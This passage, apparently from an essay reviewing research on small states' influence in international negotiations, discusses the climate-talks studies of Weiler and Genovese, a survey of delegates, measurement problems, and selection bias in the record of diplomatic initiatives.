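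It is less clear that speaking brings success. A 2013 article on the Council of the European Union, published by the London School of Economics, found that the governments that intervened most frequently were the least successful. A government may speak up because it is losing, or say little because it already likes the draft. According to *Small States and the 'Throughput' Legitimacy of International Organisations*, international organisations also use small states' participation to make their procedures more legitimate, so a small state may get a prominent role without much influence over the decision.

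Newer work on the climate talks supports part of Panke's argument. A project described by the French research agency ANR finds that countries with smaller delegations participate less, but that a few well-chosen delegates can make up for this and sometimes win something. Iceland, for example, obtained an exception under the Kyoto Protocol, but this took so much of its diplomatic capacity that the researchers do not consider it a sustainable strategy for small states.

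Negotiators' own ratings are another measure of influence. Between May 2018 and July 2019, 997 delegates to 49 international organisations rated how far final outcomes usually reflected their country's position, giving an average of 3.58 on a scale from one to five. Delegates gave higher ratings if they put more work into the talks and had more freedom in how to negotiate. They gave lower ratings in larger organisations and in those where threats and demands were common. A larger economy was linked to higher ratings in some statistical models but not in others, and government effectiveness at home made no reliable difference.

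Deciding by consensus made no significant difference to satisfaction either. A rule can shift influence from one group of states to another and leave average satisfaction unchanged, so this finding need not conflict with what happened to the test ban. The survey's response rate was also low, averaging about 22 per cent per organisation. OPANAL, the Latin American nuclear agency, shared the top average of 4.33, but only three of its delegates answered.

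### Who wins in climate talks

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, compared what governments asked for with what they got. He used interviews with delegates from 58 countries, conducted in 2009 and 2010, on eight issues such as emission targets and adaptation money. Some delegates did not answer every question, which left 382 positions to compare with the agreements reached at Cancún in December 2010. He scored each position from 0 to 100:

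success = 100 × (1 − distance from position to outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

Countries with the largest economies scored more than 30 points higher than those with the smallest, other things being equal. The countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points higher than the least vulnerable. A large share of the world's emissions lowered a country's score. Taking an extreme position also lowered it, by 0.58 to 1 point for each point of distance from the average. Weiler considers this probably his strongest finding, and it helps explain why the United States had one of the lowest scores despite its large economy.

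Delegation size made no measurable difference once Weiler took the economy into account, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis Panke and others place on staff. Threats and other aggressive tactics did not help either. Cooperative tactics, such as proposing compromises, seemed to help on the issues a country cared about most.

Weiler's results support the idea that vulnerability gives a country some moral leverage, but they are not mainly about small islands. Germany and China also score as fairly vulnerable on his index. The eight issues leave out the temperature goal and loss and damage, on which the islands had their best-known successes. The study ends at Cancún, five years before Paris.

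Measuring influence by distance from the outcome has a deeper problem. Suppose governments can choose any point from 0 to 100 and would have settled on 40. One country wants 90 and works for years to move the result to 50, but its score rises only from 17 to 20. A second country wanted 50 and did nothing, and its score rises from 83 to 100. An extreme position can therefore look like a mistake even when it shifted the whole negotiation, as the islands' demand for 1.5 °C arguably did. If talks usually end near the average position, countries far from the average will also score badly whatever they do.

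Panke separates this kind of overlap from what she calls negotiation effectiveness, which is how far negotiators change the parts of a policy on which their country has a position. Effectiveness is much closer to influence, but measuring it requires finding out what would have happened otherwise, which is a great deal of work for hundreds of negotiations.

Federica Genovese explains the success of vulnerable states differently. In a 2020 book, she argues that weak states' moral authority comes from strong states, whose leaders make concessions when domestic debates about global justice push them to. Shared concern about climate change is not enough, in her view, to give weak states power. She draws on countries' position papers, the texts of climate agreements, press coverage, campaigners' statements and measures of climate risk.

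Her argument fits the climate conference in Warsaw, which opened days after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines. LSE's *The latest UN climate change conference in Warsaw* (2013) credits the Philippines with shaping discussions on deforestation and technology transfer, which had little to do with the storm. Her argument also fits the islands' alliance with the EU, and would explain why the same moral case has achieved less in Washington. Genovese's earlier paper, *Capabilities or Strategy*, has an advantage over Weiler's because it mapped countries' positions in two periods of the climate talks rather than at a single point in time.

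Weiler and Genovese agree that vulnerability can help, but their findings suggest different strategies for a small state. Weiler's findings support moderate demands and cooperative tactics. If Genovese is right, an island government should spend more of its effort on voters and journalists in rich countries. The islands did both in 2015, so their success in Paris cannot show which mattered more.

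None of these studies measures what states did after the negotiations, so they can show that a weak state got its wording into a text, but not that anyone tested fewer bombs or burned less coal as a result.

### The initiatives that nobody remembers

Case studies can cover decades of a treaty's history, but people tend to choose cases because they produced results. Suppose small and middle states launched 100 initiatives and ten succeeded. If historians wrote about eight of the successes and four of the failures, two-thirds of the initiatives they covered would be successes, compared with a tenth of all those launched.

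In May 2012, Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland challenged the permanent members of the Security Council over their use of the veto, and failed. *'Big Five' Crushes 'Small Five' Over Veto Powers* (Global Issues, 2012) reports that their resolution was dropped hours before the General Assembly was due to debate and vote on it. The article quotes the diplomat Víctor Andrés Belaúnde's joke that when a great power and a small one are in conflict at the UN, "the small power disappears". Costa Rica, Liechtenstein and Singapore later belonged to the core group that won Vanuatu's request to the World Court. Their diplomatic skill had presumably not improved much in between, but the permanent members had much less to lose from a non-binding opinion on the climate than from limits on the veto.

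Failed initiatives seem most likely to be missing from the record when they threatened something a great power values highly, so the well-known cases probably make small states look more influential on such matters than they are.

The ten cases partly correct for this because they include failures, such as the Marshall Islands' dismissed lawsuits, the islands' 1991 insurance pool and the talks on autonomous weapons. The autonomous weapons coalition had a cross-regional core group, a friendly chair and a network of campaigners, so these cannot be enough for success.

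But each of these failures got far enough to produce a judgment, a draft or a vote. An idea that a foreign minister dropped after one call from Washington leaves much less of a record. The ten cases also lack a comparison group of agreements that great powers made mostly by themselves, such as the partial test ban of 1963, so it is hard to say how much leadership by small and middle states adds.

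A better test would begin with a complete set of cases, such as every disarmament proposal that small and middle states have put to the General Assembly since 1958, including those they withdrew. Researchers would also have to decide how long to wait before calling a proposal a failure. Ireland, for example, withdrew its first resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Assembly adopted a stronger one three years later.
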